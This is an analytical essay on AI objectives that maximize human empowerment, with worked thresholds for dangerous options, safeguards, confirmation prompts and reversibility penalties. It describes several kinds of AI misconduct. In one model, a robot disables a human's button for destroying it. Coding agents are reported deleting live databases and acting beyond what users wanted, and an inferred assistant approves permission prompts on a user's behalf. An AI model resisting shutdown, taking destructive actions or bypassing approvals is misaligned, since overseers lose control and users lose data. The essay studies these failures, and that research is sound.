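An unpressed demolition button adds 0.17 bits of empowerment for someone with eight ordinary outcomes to choose from. Once she presses it, she has little or nothing left to control. An assistant deciding whether to install the button should weigh the small gain at every step she leaves it unpressed against the large loss once she presses it. Whether it does depends on how it looks ahead.

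Salge and Polani use a cliff to illustrate how a dangerous option can add to empowerment. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment may prefer to stand at the edge, because jumping is one more thing it could do. It won't actually jump, since it would end up broken at the bottom or face a long climb back. This reassurance depends on the same agent choosing both where to stand and whether to jump. Under a human-empowerment objective, the assistant chooses where the person stands, but she decides whether to jump, so nothing guarantees that she won't.

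Salge and Polani add that random disturbances pull the agent slightly back from the edge, because it might fall by accident. This pull is weak. Suppose a person has eight ordinary moves, each with a chance s of a slip over the edge, and can also jump on purpose. Her one-step capacity at the edge is

C = log₂(1 + 2^(3 − H(s)/(1 − s))), where H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

Her capacity at the edge stays above the 3 bits she has on safe ground until s, the chance that a move there ends in a fall, reaches about 2.9%. An assistant that looks one step ahead would place her at the edge even if that chance were 1 in 40. Slippery ground lowers her capacity, but the chance that she mistakes the edge for a path doesn't, because capacity assumes that she chooses her actions freely and without error.

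### How likely a press has to be

Now let the assistant add up her one-step empowerment over all future steps, with each step counting d times as much as the one before. She has N ordinary outcomes. If she also has a fatal button, she presses it with probability e at each step, and her empowerment is 0 from then on. (The number e is a very simple behavior model, a prediction of what the person will actually do, mistakes included.) Without the button, the total is

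V₀ = log₂ N + d log₂ N + d² log₂ N + … = log₂ N / (1 − d)

With the button, she has log₂(N + 1) bits now and a chance of only 1 − e of being alive at the next step, so the total is

V₁ = log₂(N + 1) / (1 − d(1 − e))

The assistant hands over the button if V₁ is larger than V₀, which happens when

e < ((1 − d)/d) × (log₂(N + 1)/log₂ N − 1)

With eight ordinary outcomes and d = 0.99, her future without the button is worth 300 bits. The button adds 0.17 bits at each step, and at the break-even point, pressing it loses her the remaining 297 bits. Dividing 0.17 by 297 gives a threshold of about 1 in 1,750. At d = 0.9, the remaining future is worth 27 bits, and the threshold is about 1 in 160.

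If each step is a day, a 1 in 1,750 chance per step means the person would press the button after a little under five years on average. An assistant with d = 0.99 would install a fatal button in the home of someone it expected to press it after six years on average.

A longer horizon helps less than it appears to from these numbers, because a more patient assistant accepts a lower risk per step but about the same risk overall. With d = 0.9 the assistant effectively looks about 10 steps ahead, and with d = 0.99 about 100. At the break-even point, the chance that she presses the button within that time is about 6% in both cases. A press loses more reward when the future counts for more, but the bonus for having the button also lasts longer, so the two effects nearly cancel.

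The number of options she already has makes a much bigger difference:

| Ordinary outcomes | Highest acceptable e at d = 0.9 | Highest acceptable e at d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any |
| 2 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 170 |
| 8 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 1,750 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 62,000 | 1 in 680,000 |

The objective protects someone with a thousand options fairly well, but not someone with two, because the button adds more to her score and she has less to lose. If she has only one possible outcome, her score is already 0, the same as if she were dead, so any button improves it, even one she is certain to press immediately. This is a serious flaw in an objective meant to help people with little power.

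The threshold is even higher when the dangerous option is also useful. Suppose a machine doubles her ordinary outcomes from 8 to 16 but can also kill her. Not counting death as an outcome, her empowerment rises from 3 bits to 4, and the threshold at d = 0.99 is about 1 in 300 per step. Over a hundred steps, that is a 29% chance of death. People accept some danger in return for useful machines, but very few would accept that much.

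Many irreversible actions aren't fatal, and the formula extends to them. Let h be her empowerment without the lever, h′ her empowerment while she has it, and b what remains after she uses it. If b is less than h, the assistant hands it over when

e < ((1 − d)/d) × (h′ − h)/(h − b)

For a fatal button, b is 0, which gives the earlier formula. The result is worse for the archive. Suppose she can already use the lights and the ventilation, which gives four outcomes, or 2 bits. Unlocking the sprinkler switch raises this to 3 bits. If she then uses the sprinklers and ruins the records, she still has the lights and the ventilation, so she is back at 2 bits. By this measure she has lost nothing, so the assistant unlocks the switch however likely she is to use it. The records count only if they let her do something she couldn't do without them.

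### Planners that miss the loss

All of this assumes an assistant that adds up later empowerment. Salge and Polani mostly discuss a simpler, greedy method, in which the agent calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to next and picks the state with the highest. A state with the button has 3.17 bits of empowerment and a state without it has 3, so a greedy assistant installs the button regardless of the probability e.

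Measuring over longer sequences of actions doesn't fix this, because it can shrink the button's bonus toward zero but never make it negative. For the loss to count, the assistant has to predict where the person will actually be later and how much control she will have there. Salge and Polani acknowledge a related limit. Their robot might stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit, but it would have to look much further ahead to recognize the benefit of environmental laws, which prevent later damage by restricting what people can do now.

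*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds up empowerment over time so that the assistant will lead the person to states where she has more influence later. If she dies, all the later terms are zero. But each term measures how much her current action affects the state at a random later time, which is 100 steps ahead on average when d = 0.99. This favors actions with lasting effects.

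A fatal button has a permanent effect. Suppose the panel's eight settings last only until the next step and she uses them equally often. Each action determines only about 0.0005 bits of the later state, because she will probably have changed the setting many times by then. Adding a fatal button that she presses once in a thousand steps on average raises this to about 0.004 bits per action, because a press fully determines the later state. Even after subtracting what she loses by dying, the discounted total is about seven times higher with the button. If the ordinary settings left permanent traces instead, the same button would lower the total by about a sixth.

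How the assistant evaluates a fatal button can therefore depend on something as irrelevant as whether the light settings leave a record. The paper's guarantee about reward doesn't apply here because it requires every state to remain reachable.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham expect their robot, which also plans for a person's future power, to make the same kind of trade-off. If it could give someone the means to harm herself, it would weigh the temporary increase in her power against the power she might lose later, and would provide the means only if it believed she most probably wouldn't harm herself with them. This applies to a robot that gives her future power substantial weight. If it gave the future little weight, hardly anything would offset the temporary increase.

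This is a hypothesis about the robot's behavior, not a theorem, and the paper doesn't quantify "most probably". Unlike the simple sum, the paper's objective gives extra weight to periods when people have little power, which should make the robot more cautious. Still, the table shows how much the meaning of "most probably" can vary with the discount factor and the number of options the person has.

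### When the objective protects people

The argument that rewarding an AI for human empowerment would protect people starts from the fact that dead people have no empowerment. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocks a person's way, and a robot can safely stand in the beam. They mapped the person's empowerment for every position of the robot and found that it was highest when the robot blocked the laser, because she could then walk past, and low when the robot stood right next to her, in her way. The robot had a reason to block the beam only when she was close enough to pass it.

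They also describe a computer game by Guckelsberger and colleagues, in which a companion character fights alongside the player. The companion looked two steps ahead and maximized a mixture of its own empowerment, the player's, and the influence of one on the other, with no programmed penalty for death. In one sequence, when two enemies threatened them both, the companion first got itself out of danger, then rescued the player, and finally defended itself.

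These are easy cases, however, because the laser and the enemies only take options away. There is no bonus to weigh against the danger, so removing them raises the score at any discount factor. A fatal button is harder because it adds an option as well as a danger.

Another simulation with the same game shows how much the companion's behavior depends on its model of the player. The player could shoot an arrow that would kill the companion. The companion's model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, so it stayed out of the line of fire and tended to avoid the player altogether. Guckelsberger and colleagues made it less inclined to flee by adding a "trust" assumption that the player would never do anything to kill it, which sets e to 0 in the formula. This assumption is sensible for a companion that would otherwise avoid the player, but an assistant that assumed a person would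 never harm herself would have no reason to withhold a fatal button.

Jacob Cannell, a blogger on AI safety and neuroscience who was running a startup when *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* discussed his ideas, argued in an online exchange that long-term empowerment deals with such cases correctly. His critic had pointed out that people often give up power for safety, and listed fences that stop people from falling down stairs, restrictions on dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets without exposed wires. The critic also said that it would be terrible for an AI to teach people an easy way to build a nuclear weapon in a garage. (That example mainly concerns harm to others, which a sum over one person's options leaves out.)

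Cannell replied that these are all trade-offs within empowerment. Death and disability are extremely disempowering, so a fence can increase a person's empowerment overall. Addiction is disempowering too, so committing in advance not to use a drug can leave someone with more options than keeping the choice open.

His arithmetic is right when people are likely enough to get hurt. Take a toddler with eight ordinary outcomes, d = 0.99 and one step per day. A fence that removes only the option of a fatal fall raises her total if the daily chance of such a fall is more than 1 in 1,750. If the typical fall instead permanently removes a tenth of her 3 bits, the threshold is 1 in 175. A toddler's risk next to open stairs may well be above both thresholds, while an adult's would be far below them, which roughly matches where people put up fences. For a drug that permanently halves someone's empowerment,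 the threshold is about 1 in 870.

The socket is a problem for Cannell, though. A covered socket powers a lamp as well as an exposed one does, and the exposed wire adds only the option of electrocuting oneself. For an adult who would touch it less often than once in 1,750 days, the formula scores the exposed wire higher. Nobody wants this option, and most people would pay a little to be rid of it. People remove dangerous options whenever they can do so without losing anything they care about, but an AI pursuing this objective would remove one only if the person were likely enough to use it.

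The critic then argued that Cannell's answer requires a model of human irrationality, because a perfectly rational person doesn't make simple, avoidable mistakes and so doesn't need a fence. Modeling irrationality is hard and poorly defined, and the critic thought it contains most of the difficulty of the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue what people actually want). Cannell answered that the AI doesn't need to model irrationality and generally shouldn't. Even if a child doesn't understand what the fence is for, the AI should calculate her empowerment using its own, better model of the world, which predicts that the fence will save her from death or injury.

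These claims are about two different quantities in the formula. With a better model of the world, the assistant can predict what happens after a fall, which gives it the zero. It can't work out e unless the model also predicts what the child will do. If the assistant assumes that she chooses perfectly and would never step off the edge, then e is 0 and the fence only takes away an option, however well the assistant understands stairs. The critic is right that the assistant needs to predict mistakes.

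Cannell is also right that predicting mistakes doesn't require a theory of irrationality. The assistant only has to know how often children fall, and accident statistics may be enough for that. It doesn't have to work out what the child was trying to do or why she failed, so its task is much easier than separating a person's real goals from her errors.

Nobody has such statistics for a new lever, and the thresholds are low enough for this to matter. If the assistant sees someone use the panel for n steps and never press the button, it can be 95% confident only that e is below about 3/n. To be that confident that e is under 1 in 1,750, it would need about 5,250 steps without a press, which is more than 14 years of daily use. People also change, so even that record might be of little use for predicting what she does the following year.

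### Irreversible choices that people want

The probability e includes both accidental and deliberate presses. Someone who has thought for years about an irreversible step and is now sure of it has a high e, so the formula rates her as a greater danger to herself than someone who is merely clumsy. The assistant's reason to keep the button from her therefore grows as she becomes more certain of what she wants.

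This kind of obstruction occurs in Du and colleagues' lunar-landing game, an early experiment with a small learning system but probably still the clearest example. The player steers a craft with one main thruster and two side thrusters and tries to land between two flags at a random site. The copilot has access to the craft's state and the player's last 20 inputs, but not to the location of the flags. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for landing at the right place plus a bonus for the variety of positions the craft could still reach.

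Du and colleagues first tested bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots that had various handicaps, and 0.001 worked best. For a pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time, the bonus raised the share of successful landings from 8.5% with an ordinary copilot to 30.7%. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the bonus made almost no difference (38.4% without it and 37.3% with it).

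They then recruited 20 people, gave them 25 practice rounds, and had them play 50 rounds with each copilot without telling them how the two differed. The copilots kept learning as people played, which was an important part of the experiment. The average success rate was 17% without the bonus and 33% with it, a statistically significant difference. Players also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 on a 7-point scale, against 5.55 for the other). Their comments suggested that it held the craft steadier but gave them less control over the side thrusters.

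A simplified calculation shows why the copilot hovered when the weight was too high. Let R be the reward for landing, V the variety bonus per step in the air before weighting, c its weight, and T the number of steps for which the copilot could keep hovering. A landed craft has nowhere left to go, so its bonus is about 0. Ignoring discounting, the copilot prefers to land only if

R > cVT

From the bonus alone, a perfect landing and a craft stuck on the ground look the same. Only R distinguishes them.

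A commenter who cited this experiment in response to Cannell's essay concluded that human empowerment isn't safe to maximize, however carefully one defines it. Cannell attributed the hovering to the settings, since the copilot did help with the right weight, and tuning settings by trial and error is normal in machine learning. But a good weight exists in this game only because the designers knew that players want to land and included R. With a pure human-empowerment objective, R = 0, and no positive value of c makes the assistant land. Cannell also replied that a real landing would open up new options. By that reasoning, the assistant would support an irreversible choice whenever it leads to more options, whether or not the person wants it.

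Cannell also argued that many apparent sacrifices of empowerment convert one form of it into another. Money spent on an evening with friends can increase social influence, and a trip in a submarine gives knowledge and a good story. That seems partly right, and a measure that counted only money would miss it. The commenter's hardest example was suicide, which another reader had raised first. Cannell thought the objective gives the correct answer here. He imagined a happy man, Bob, who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumor. Before the accident, Bob would have wanted help in such a case, and even afterwards he would probably accept a cure.

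This argument is strong in a case like Bob's, but it relies on what Bob wants before and after the accident, not on how many outcomes he can reach. The same test can favor a choice that reduces empowerment when applied to other irreversible decisions. A couple who want a child would object beforehand to an assistant that got in their way, and most parents would object afterwards as well.

Myers and colleagues give this example as perhaps the main risk of their approach. They don't want assistants to stop families from having children, even though a family with a child has far fewer options for vacations. Suppose a child reduces a family's possible vacations from 16 to 8. That lowers empowerment by 1 bit at every later step, or 99 bits in total at d = 0.99, and the objective doesn't offset this loss by counting the parents' wish for a child. The parents' decision shouldn't depend on whether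 the assistant calculates a net gain, even if, as one could argue along Cannell's lines, children bring new relationships and help in old age.

Measuring power by the goals a person can attain helps somewhat. Having a child is then a goal like any other, and an assistant that always prevented it would lower the would-be parents' score. For this reason, Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to carry out irreversible commands eventually.

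In another of their models, though, the robot blocks an irreversible choice. A person has more power with the robot's help than without it. She may have a button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it. The robot predicts how likely she is to press each button and can disable either. For most values of these probabilities and of the power at stake, it leaves the pause button working, because she would lose its help only temporarily, but disables the destroy button, because she would lose its help permanently.

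The extended formula gives a similar result. Suppose the option to destroy the robot adds 1 bit, and losing the robot's help costs 2 bits at every later step. At d = 0.99, the robot disables the button if it expects her to press it more often than about once in 200 steps. This result depends on the robot being worth 2 bits to her. The robot makes that estimate itself, so the estimate may be unreliable if she wants to destroy the robot because it has started to malfunction.

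## Safeguards, delays and confirmation steps

A safeguard is a barrier, delay, limit or confirmation step between a human action and its effect, and its main benefit is to catch mistakes. A fence on the stairs, for example, can raise a child's long-run score, but only if the assistant predicts that she might fall. Channel capacity includes no such prediction, so it omits this benefit while still counting the options that the safeguard removes as a loss.

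A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this precise. Suppose a person's action A passes through a safeguard, which lets through a possibly different action A′, and A′ then affects the state S′:

A → A′ → S′

However the safeguard works, I(A;S′) can't be larger than I(A′;S′), because information lost along the way can't reappear later. Capacity with the safeguard is therefore at most what it was without it. An assistant that maximizes capacity has no reason to add such a safeguard, and it has a reason to remove any that lowers the score. (The theorem covers only safeguards that respond to nothing but the person's command. A thermostat that senses drafts and compensates for them can raise capacity, because it reduces noise.)

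### What a safeguard costs in bits

An interlock is a device that blocks a control unless some condition holds. On the control panel with the lights, the ventilation and the archive sprinklers, an interlock could block the sprinkler switch unless there is a fire. On an ordinary day this leaves four of the eight results and lowers the person's empowerment from 3 bits to 2. A more permissive interlock might block the sprinklers only while the lights are on, when someone could be working in the archive. That leaves six results, or 2.58 bits. Removing M of N results reduces empowerment by log₂(N/(N − M)) bits, whichever results they are. A broken light switch would also leave her with four results, so by this measure it is as bad as the interlock that protects the archive.

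A delay uses up steps within the horizon, even though it doesn't remove any single result. Suppose again that each setting of the panel leaves its own lasting trace. With four free steps and eight choices at each, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible endings, or 12 bits. If every second step is a confirmation instead, each pair of steps has nine possible results, because she can confirm one of the eight settings or cancel. Two pairs give 9 × 9 = 81 endings, or 6.3 bits. The confirmations reduce her empowerment by almost half, although she can still choose every setting.

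A designer can reduce this cost by asking only about the dangerous settings. Suppose the four settings without sprinklers take effect at once and the four with sprinklers need a confirmation. Let E(n) be the number of endings when n steps remain. A harmless setting uses one step. A sprinkler setting uses two and ends in one of five ways, since she can confirm any of the four or cancel. This gives

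E(n) = 4E(n − 1) + 5E(n − 2)

with E(0) = 1. E(1) is 5, because on the last step she can make one of the four harmless settings or place an order that she has no time left to confirm. Working upwards gives E(4) = 625, or 9.3 bits. Asking about half the settings costs 2.7 bits, compared with 5.7 for asking about all of them. That is still a cost, and the measure offers no benefit to set against it.

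How much a delay reduces empowerment also depends on whether earlier settings leave traces. If only the final position of the switches counts, requiring a confirmation removes all 3 bits at a horizon of one step, because nothing can take effect in time. At a horizon of two steps it removes none, because the person can again reach all eight positions. If the traces last, the loss grows by another 2.8 bits with every two steps added to the horizon.

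The value of the confirmation step itself depends on which version of empowerment the designer uses. Channel capacity gives a full bit to any question whose two answers have different results, however people actually answer it. Effective empowerment, the version that Myers and colleagues base on the person's real behavior, gives much less. If she answers "yes" 99% of the time, her answer carries at most

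−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

A confirmation step that the user approves 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits, while a step in which she chooses evenly among eight settings carries 3 bits, about 37 times as much. If each confirmation takes two seconds, a hundred of them take a little over three minutes and stop one mistake. The bits are the same whether that mistake would have left a light on or ruined an archive, although the confirmations are a poor use of her time in the first case and an excellent one in the second.

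### Completing what is predictable

The assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained to write predictable code and leave the real decisions to the programmer relies on the same calculation. They start from the mutual information between the next piece of text the person writes and the text that follows later. This can't exceed the entropy of the next piece:

I(next; later) ≤ H(next)

If a language model can easily predict what a programmer will write next, the entropy of that text, H(next), is small, so writing it herself gives her little influence over the program. The assistant should therefore write it for her.

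To turn this into training data, they cut existing programs at random points and had an untrained language model calculate the probability p of the text that came next. They then took the longest stretch for which

−log₂ p < η

and trained the assistant to produce exactly that stretch. The threshold η sets how much the assistant may presume. With η = 4, the whole stretch needs a probability above 1/16, and with η = 0.32 it needs one above 80%. If the model gives each word fragment a 90% chance, the first threshold allows 26 fragments in a row and the second allows 2.

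The programs were a language model's attempts at 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, so the training required no human feedback and no record of what people accept. In tests on 554 other problems, with a language model playing the programmer, the smallest assistant had more than twice the success rate of the best alternative.

In the study with 18 human programmers, each participant worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was the trained assistant with η = 4, and the other was the untrained, capped model.

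| Average result | Trained assistant | Capped model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These averages imply that participants accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and about 21 from the other, so the trained assistant's advantage was that it interrupted less and needed less repair. This is consistent with 78% of participants preferring it. Participants also rated its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but with 18 people that could easily be chance.

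The rule makes sense for this kind of work because the programmer sees each suggestion before accepting it, can delete it afterwards, and has test cases that reveal many errors. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the rule to agents that notice when a person's next action is predictable and take it for her. They don't discuss permission prompts, and nobody seems to have trained an assistant on them in this way.

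The following is therefore an inference from their rule, not one of their findings. Routine approvals are very predictable. If a person approves 99% of requests and the model can't tell which ones she will refuse, each "yes" uses only 0.0145 bits of the threshold. Training examples could then contain runs of up to 275 approvals at η = 4, and up to 22 at η = 0.32. On average, she would have refused almost three of those 275 requests. A refusal uses 6.64 bits, more than either threshold allows, so no training example would include one. The assistant would learn to answer "yes" on her behalf and occasionally to stop and wait, but never to answer "no".

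A better predictor would help. If it assigned a low probability to the user agreeing to delete a customer database, the assistant would leave that question to her. But this protects her only if she would refuse, because the rule depends on what she is likely to do, and a careless approval can be as predictable as a careful one.

### Asking again when people make mistakes

Heitzig and Potham show that an assistant can have a reason to ask for confirmation if its objective accounts for human mistakes. They replace capacity with the person's chance of reaching each of her possible goals, given how she actually behaves.

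In their example, the person wants either A or B, and each of her inputs is wrong with probability ε. The assistant commits in advance to acting only after k matching inputs, meaning one order and k − 1 confirmations. If all k are right, she gets what she wants. If all k are wrong, the assistant does the opposite. If they don't match, she starts again. Each input takes one step, and a goal reached a step later counts γ times as much. Her chance of success, discounted for delay, is

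C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

The numerator covers success in the first round. The term 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ in the denominator is the chance that the inputs don't match, and dividing by the denominator adds in all the later rounds.

At a discount factor of 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, one order without a confirmation gives 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. For an order and one confirmation, the inputs are both right with probability 0.81, both wrong with probability 0.01 and mismatched with probability 0.18, so

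C = 0.9801 × 0.81 / (1 − 0.9801 × 0.18) ≈ 0.964

| Inputs required | Chance of the wrong result | Average number of steps | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
| One order, one confirmation | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| One order, two confirmations | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

The assistant therefore asks once. The first confirmation prevents almost nine errors in a hundred for about one and a half extra steps. A further confirmation prevents about one more in a hundred and takes longer to do it. (*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives two confirmations for the same error rate and discount factor, but the 2026 formula gives one.)

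At an error rate of 1%, the score is 0.9801 without a confirmation and 0.9796 with one, so the assistant acts without asking. The break-even error rate is about 1.05%, close to the 1% that each step of delay takes off the score. When γ is close to 1, Heitzig and Potham find that the best number of inputs, k, is roughly ln(1 − γ)/ln ε. The assistant adds inputs until the chance that all of them are wrong is about as small as the fraction of the score lost to one more step. At an error rate of 30% it asks for two confirmations, but above about 48% it asks for none, because the human's answers are hardly better than chance.

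An assistant that maximizes channel capacity would not ask for confirmation at any error rate, and Heitzig and Potham add that the discounted version used by Myers and colleagues would obey right away. Heitzig and Potham's measure has the advantage of taking mistakes into account without requiring the assistant to know whether the person wants A or B.

However, the model leaves out the stakes. It counts both goals equally, so the formula gives the same answer whether the order is to dim the lights or to soak the archive. At an error rate of 1%, the assistant would do either without asking. In their discussion, Heitzig and Potham add that waiting before an irreversible action also lets the person keep her power to decide for longer. The formula doesn't include this reason to wait, because it assumes an assistant that takes into account only her power at that moment.

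Adding the stakes changes the result considerably. Suppose getting the wrong result does L times as much harm as getting the right one does good. At an error rate of 1%, the scores become approximately

- 0.9801 − 0.0099L without a confirmation
- 0.9796 − 0.0001L with one confirmation

One confirmation is then better than none once L exceeds about 0.05, so even a minor harm justifies asking. At L = 1,000, two confirmations are better than one. But someone has to set L, because it can't be derived from a measure that counts every goal equally.

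### How people answer permission prompts

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, so that someone who gave a wrong order is no more likely than usual to confirm it by mistake. A good deal of evidence against this comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many of them ask for permission before running a risky command.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently don't agree to everything.

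People reject 39% of plans and refuse 3% of permission prompts, so each decision carries up to 0.96 bits of information for a plan and up to 0.19 bits for a prompt. An assistant trained to leave people the unpredictable decisions would therefore tend to keep asking them to review plans but answer the permission prompts itself. People also pay more attention to plans than to prompts, which supports the rule.

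Anthropic also tested whether people read the prompts. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may do better on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces most of these prompts. Still, the setting alone is unlikely to explain such a low catch rate.

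These numbers nearly eliminate the benefit of asking in Heitzig and Potham's example. Suppose 10% of the person's orders are wrong, she always confirms a correct order, and she notices a wrong one only 13.6% of the time. With γ = 0.99, one confirmation then raises the score from 0.891 to only 0.894. If she notices only 5%, it lowers the score to 0.886, and the assistant does better not to ask. (This borrows a figure about commands that an agent proposed and applies it to a person's own orders, so it is only an illustration.)

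If people approve a clearly dangerous command 86.4% of the time, a model that has learned this rate and recognizes the danger can still easily predict "yes". That answer uses up 0.21 bits, which is below even the stricter threshold of 0.32. The assistant could therefore model a person very accurately and still approve the command for her, because she would have approved it herself.

Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had created rules that approve some commands automatically. The Decoder, reporting on another Anthropic study, writes that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that more experienced users grant the agent more autonomy. They may have learned to trust it, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study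 of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

User review fails partly because of the prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

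This evidence shows how people treat safeguards, delays and confirmation steps. An assistant that learned from their behavior would see many examples of people skipping safeguards, but none of the evidence comes from an assistant trained to maximize empowerment.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, lost a database after skipping several safeguards. He explains in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he managed his website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing what exists. He had left that file on his old laptop, so Claude Code planned to create about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. Because he was running Claude Code in the mode that skips permission checks, it started creating them before he could work out what was wrong.

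Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to show him a list before deleting anything, and to delete only the new resources. While it did so, he copied the original file to the new laptop, and the agent unpacked the file into the folder it was using. The agent then suggested deleting everything with one command, because deleting the resources one by one was boring. Grigorev agreed, without noticing that the file now listed his live website. The command deleted the database and its automatic backups. According to Fortune (2026), the database held years of course data. The hosting company, Amazon Web Services, still had a hidden copy and restored it after about 24 hours.

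Deleting resources one at a time was slow, and the list took time to read, so both seemed like unnecessary work until they would have mattered. But Grigorev approved the last command himself, so it isn't clear that another prompt would have saved the database. He draws a similar conclusion and argues that an agent shouldn't have access to a live database.

A safeguard that doesn't rely on the user's attention may therefore work better than a prompt. In Anthropic's new default, auto mode, a separate AI model checks each risky action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands used in the test with paid testers. In the earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by something the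 user had said or approved earlier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The capacity measure treats automatic blocking as an interlock, so it counts the blocking only as a loss of options.

Grigorev's repairs included two kinds of safeguard that an empowerment objective would score very differently. He turned on deletion protection, which removes one of his options by blocking the command that destroyed the database. He also set up a nightly copy of the data that survives if the database is deleted. The copy removes no options, and an assistant that adds up his later empowerment has a reason to create it, because he would keep most of his options after a mistake. The startup PocketOS had no such copy when an agent erased its database in April 2026. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's hosting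 service let a single request delete the data and its backups without confirmation. A separate backup would have limited the damage there too, but only because data can be copied, and losses that nobody can restore need a safeguard that works before the action is taken.

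## Adding a penalty for irreversible change

Designers can also build some protection into the objective by adding a reversibility term, which penalizes the AI for making earlier states unreachable. Researchers first developed such penalties for a different problem, the side effects of incomplete rewards. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the way. Nobody can list everything the robot shouldn't break, but a general penalty for lasting change would discourage such damage.

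An assistant that maximizes human empowerment would subtract the penalty from the person's empowerment:

score = empowerment − β × irreversible change

The weight β is the number of bits of empowerment that the assistant would give up to avoid one unit of irreversible change.

### Counting lost states

The simplest penalty depends only on whether there is a way back to an earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. They proposed relative reachability instead:

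d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if x can be reached with certainty and 0 if x can't be reached. Because of the max, only losses of reachability count, so a newly reachable state can't make up for a lost one.

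A penalty for lost empowerment can miss irreversible changes that a relative reachability penalty detects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys a dish of sushi and puts a vase in its place. One state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable, so empowerment can stay the same. Empowerment also doesn't reflect the loss of the archive. Relative reachability does, because four of the eight states, those with an intact archive, become unreachable, which gives a penalty of 1/2.

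Suppose the demolition button is behind a locked cover on a panel with eight ordinary outcomes. Unlocking the cover makes a ninth outcome reachable and removes none, so the penalty is 0. The penalty applies only when the button is pressed, which puts eight of the nine outcomes out of reach, for a penalty of 8/9. If the assistant looks one step ahead and expects a press with probability 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty is β × 0.001 × 8/9. This outweighs the 0.17 bits that the button adds only if β is above about 190 bits.

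That weight doesn't work in other cases. The sprinkler switch adds a full bit and puts half the states at risk, so at the same probability the penalty needs a weight of 2,000. If the designer distinguishes a thousand kinds of ruin from which the person can choose, the button adds 6.98 bits and a press loses only 8 of 1,008 states, so the weight has to be about 880,000. At that weight, the assistant would refuse a machine that doubled the person's options if it had more than a 1 in 780,000 chance per step of eliminating eight of her nine states.

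Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, possibly learned from human feedback, since people care much more about some states than others. This would help with the archive, but choosing the weights again requires some knowledge of what people value.

### Who pays when a person presses the button

The result also depends on the baseline. The most obvious choice is the assistant's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry human. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline and a relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt, although this had nothing to do with its task. An assistant with the same baseline would try to stop a person from doing anything irreversible, including eating.

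An inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the assistant had never acted. The human would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the assistant receives no penalty for that. If the assistant unlocked the demolition button and she pressed it, the assistant does receive a penalty, because she couldn't have pressed it without help. This seems a fair way to assign responsibility.

However, this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo good deeds. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With some versions of the penalty, including all those that counted gains as well as losses, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Under such a penalty, an assistant that saved someone's life would be penalized at every later step for the difference between her being alive and being dead. At a weight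 of 190 bits, the penalty would be well over 100 bits per step for someone whose empowerment is 3 bits, so the assistant would score higher by not saving her. The penalty avoids this problem if it counts only losses and doesn't discount slower routes.

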